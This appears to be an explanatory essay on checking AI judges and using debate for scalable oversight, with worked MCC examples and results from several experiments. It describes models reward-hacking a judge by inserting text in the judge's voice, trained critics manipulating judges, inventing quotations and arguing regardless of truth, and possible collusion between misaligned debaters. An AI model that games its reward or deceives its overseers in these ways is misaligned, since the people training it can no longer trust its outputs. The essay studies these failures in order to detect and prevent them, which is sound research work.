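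Developers can also give a language model a problem, an answer and some instructions, and have it decide for itself whether the answer is correct. Its decision is right if it matches the facts, and a person's verdict is only evidence of what the facts are. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was more accurate overall than people's majority verdicts, so training it to agree with those people on every sentence would have made it less accurate. When such a model disagrees with a person, developers need an expert or an answer key to find out which is right.

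For some questions, such as how much disruption a city should accept for a faster bus service, people's views are the standard for judging an answer. A model may predict what residents would say, but its prediction is correct only if they would actually say it.

Developers need to consult people here even if a model can predict a committee's decisions accurately enough to replace its meetings. They can learn that the predictions are accurate only by asking people, and they have to ask again as values change or new situations arise. A harder objection to consulting people is that their answers depend on how a question is worded and what they have recently read. Developers could ask people to deliberate, or look for conclusions that hold up across different wordings, but choosing between these approaches is also a value judgement.

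Many tasks require judgements about both facts and values. An AI judge may know better than most patients how much a treatment extends life, but the patient has to decide whether the extra months are worth the side effects. A single overall rating mixes the two judgements, so developers who want to automate part of the judging should collect them separately.

### Checking an AI judge

An AI judge that starts out accurate can become unreliable as the model in training learns to exploit its mistakes. Developers can check for this in four steps:

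1. Before training, they collect human or expert verdicts on a set of answers that nobody uses to train or adjust the judge.
2. They compare the AI judge's verdicts with these.
3. At intervals during training, they take new answers from the current model, collect verdicts on them from people who can't see the AI judge's, and compare again.
4. If agreement falls below a limit they set in advance, they stop training on the AI judge's rewards and return to people while they repair the judge.

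Like a reward model, the judge has to be checked on fresh answers from the current model. It could assess every original answer correctly and still approve nonsense in the new ones.

Suppose that experts find 50 of 100 answers correct at each of two checks, and that the AI judge gives these verdicts:

| | Early check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (TP) | 40 | 40 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 10 |
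| Incorrect answers approved (FP) | 20 | 35 |
| Incorrect answers rejected (TN) | 30 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% |

Kenton and colleagues measure a judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

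For the two checks, this gives:

Early: (40 × 30 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) ≈ 0.41

Later: (40 × 15 − 35 × 10) ÷ √(75 × 50 × 50 × 25) ≈ 0.12

The model is no better than before, but its approval rate has risen from 60% to 75%, which is how reward hacking shows up. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think training was going well, because the rate would also reach 75% if the judge had stayed the same and the model had improved from 50% to 87.5% correct. Only independent verdicts can show the developer which of the two happened.

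The MCC can also mislead when used alone. In the case where the model really improved, the judge would make each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, but the MCC would still fall from 0.41 to about 0.31 because so few incorrect answers remain. Developers should therefore also look at the share of incorrect answers that the judge approves, which rises from 40% to 70% in the case of reward hacking.

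A sample of 100 answers is enough to detect a change that large, but not a small one. If the judge approved 20 of 50 incorrect answers at the first check and 25 of 50 at the later one, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, from 40% to 50%, developers would need about 385 incorrect answers at each check, or 770 answers per check if half are incorrect.

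### Weak models in place of people

The earlier research on AI judges used them in place of human participants. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue, with the same model and three weaker ones as judges. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and made about five million model calls. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every set.

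The comparison with judges who answered alone was less favourable. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the text-only questions without hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges did poorly partly because developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates.

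They also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a developer would use it. Judges found a lone adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges caught wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often. A developer who trained on the lone adviser's approvals would therefore risk reinforcing its mistakes. But nobody trained a model on these verdicts, so the experiment could not show whether debaters would learn to exploit the judge.

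### Training against an AI judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below 67% and soon surpassed the judge.

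The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- In the RLAIF baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in its favour.
- In debate, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted. The critic received whatever share of the votes the solver did not, and training improved both roles.
- In the third version, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. This gave an approximate ceiling for the other two.

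The researchers had the correct answers throughout but did not use them for training in the baseline and debate, to imitate a task with no answer key.

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while its MCC and the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

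With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.63% in the baseline, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered this share of the performance gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

The 45% rests on a difference of only about two percentage points and on a single training run with the answer key. If the ceiling were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if one point lower, 57%. The researchers report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

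The lasting accuracy matters more than the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. Training too long would undo much of the baseline's progress but would do little harm with debate, at least over the length of these runs.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it might not have had room to explain a subtle error to the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless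 developers impose some restriction of this kind.

Even with the limits, the critic was not honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. They consider this acceptable because developers would deploy only the solver, but they had hoped for better arguments.

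The judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, a critic trained with correct answers learned to identify wrong solutions reasonably well. When the researchers instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. A strong critic may therefore be able to identify a wrong answer without that information reaching the training signal.

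The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. The baseline model then learned to exploit the judge faster. Debate helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level debate reached with the normal judge. But the critic often invented quotations from the solution and the solver answered with accusations, so these debates were poor ones for a person to learn from, even if they produced a better solver.

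### Why other experiments disagree

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that AI judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate in only one. In one version on coding tasks, each of two debaters defended its own solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. The judge seems to have treated the debate as if one of the two confident opponents had to be right.

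Elasky and Nakasako then worked with Naman Goyal on a different design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Their later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

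| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
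| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beats consultancy in the rows for Gemini, Claude and the larger Qwen pair. But simple RLAIF resembles the "solution only" column, where the judge sees an answer without any arguments. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as after debate, so debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy made the judge worse.

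One commenter worried that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage, because when two judges are both guessing, one that approves about half of all solutions can score better than one that approves nearly all of them. The researchers then published ordinary accuracy figures. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. The advantage was statistically significant on both code and mathematics for this pair, so it was not an artefact, but its size depends heavily on the measure.

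The May paper concludes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the correct verdicts on code that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. The paper suggests testing whether both conditions hold before relying on debate for rewards. This is a sensible precaution, although the evidence comes from only five pairs of models.

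Checking may matter less than the paper suggests. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. They wrote that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict much of the time. If so, the critic does most of the supervising, and a developer who trusts the judge but not the critic gets little protection from the judge.

The results of these experiments differ partly because the critics had different goals. In the two-solution debates, each debater was defending its own solution, so neither had much reason to look closely for faults. The May critic examined one solution and was free to approve it. Nobody trained that critic, so it couldn't learn to manipulate the judge, and the experiment didn't need a strict word limit to prevent manipulation. The DeepMind critic was trained and did learn to manipulate the judge.

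The experiments also measure different things. Elasky and colleagues test whether the judge labels a fixed set of answers correctly, while Kenton and colleagues test whether a model trained on the labels gives better answers. A small advantage in labelling could grow during training, because a model that finds a flaw in the judge will exploit it repeatedly. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver's accuracy rose while its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

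It is also unclear whether the critic has to improve during training. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics worked no better than the baseline in preliminary runs, and concluded that training both sides is essential. In another experiment they cite, which imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, improving the critic added little.

### Whether people still need to judge a sample

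All these tasks had known answers, which the researchers used to show that the baseline's accuracy had fallen and that debate had prevented a similar fall. Nobody could have seen this from the rewards. On a task such as planning research, they would have no known answers with which to measure true accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible or flattering arguments may also be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

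These experiments also had no human judges. The weaker model stands in for a person overseeing a stronger system, but it shares much of its design and training data with that system. People may be less swayed by capital letters than models are, and more easily worn down by a long proof. The experiment by Carro and colleagues showed that results from one kind of judge may not apply to the other.

AI judges may now be good enough without being perfect. They are already more accurate than ordinary raters on some tasks, they can read work that no person has time for, and debate appears to make them harder to exploit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to judge the next. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but would not judge individual outputs for training. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest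 that researchers could use a more powerful model as a substitute for the truth when training smaller ones.

That substitute would work best for experiments on small models. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger one to use as a judge, and a judge from the same family may miss the same errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will have flaws that a model will learn to exploit if it is trained enough. If they are right, good results early in training are no reason to stop checking, and the check has to come from a source that wasn't used to reward the model. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

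Having people judge a sample of answers is the most obvious independent check, and it costs little for short tasks. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 770 answers take about 64 hours. Ten such checks over a training run would take about 640 hours, or $64,000 at $100 an hour.

If a task is so long that each attempt takes 50 hours to read, a single check of 770 attempts would take 38,500 hours. People would then have to read extracts, rely on summaries, or judge the few points on which two debaters disagree, all of which give a model some influence over what they see. For such tasks, the audits that Brown-Cohen and Kenton want people to do face nearly the same difficulty as the judging they would replace.
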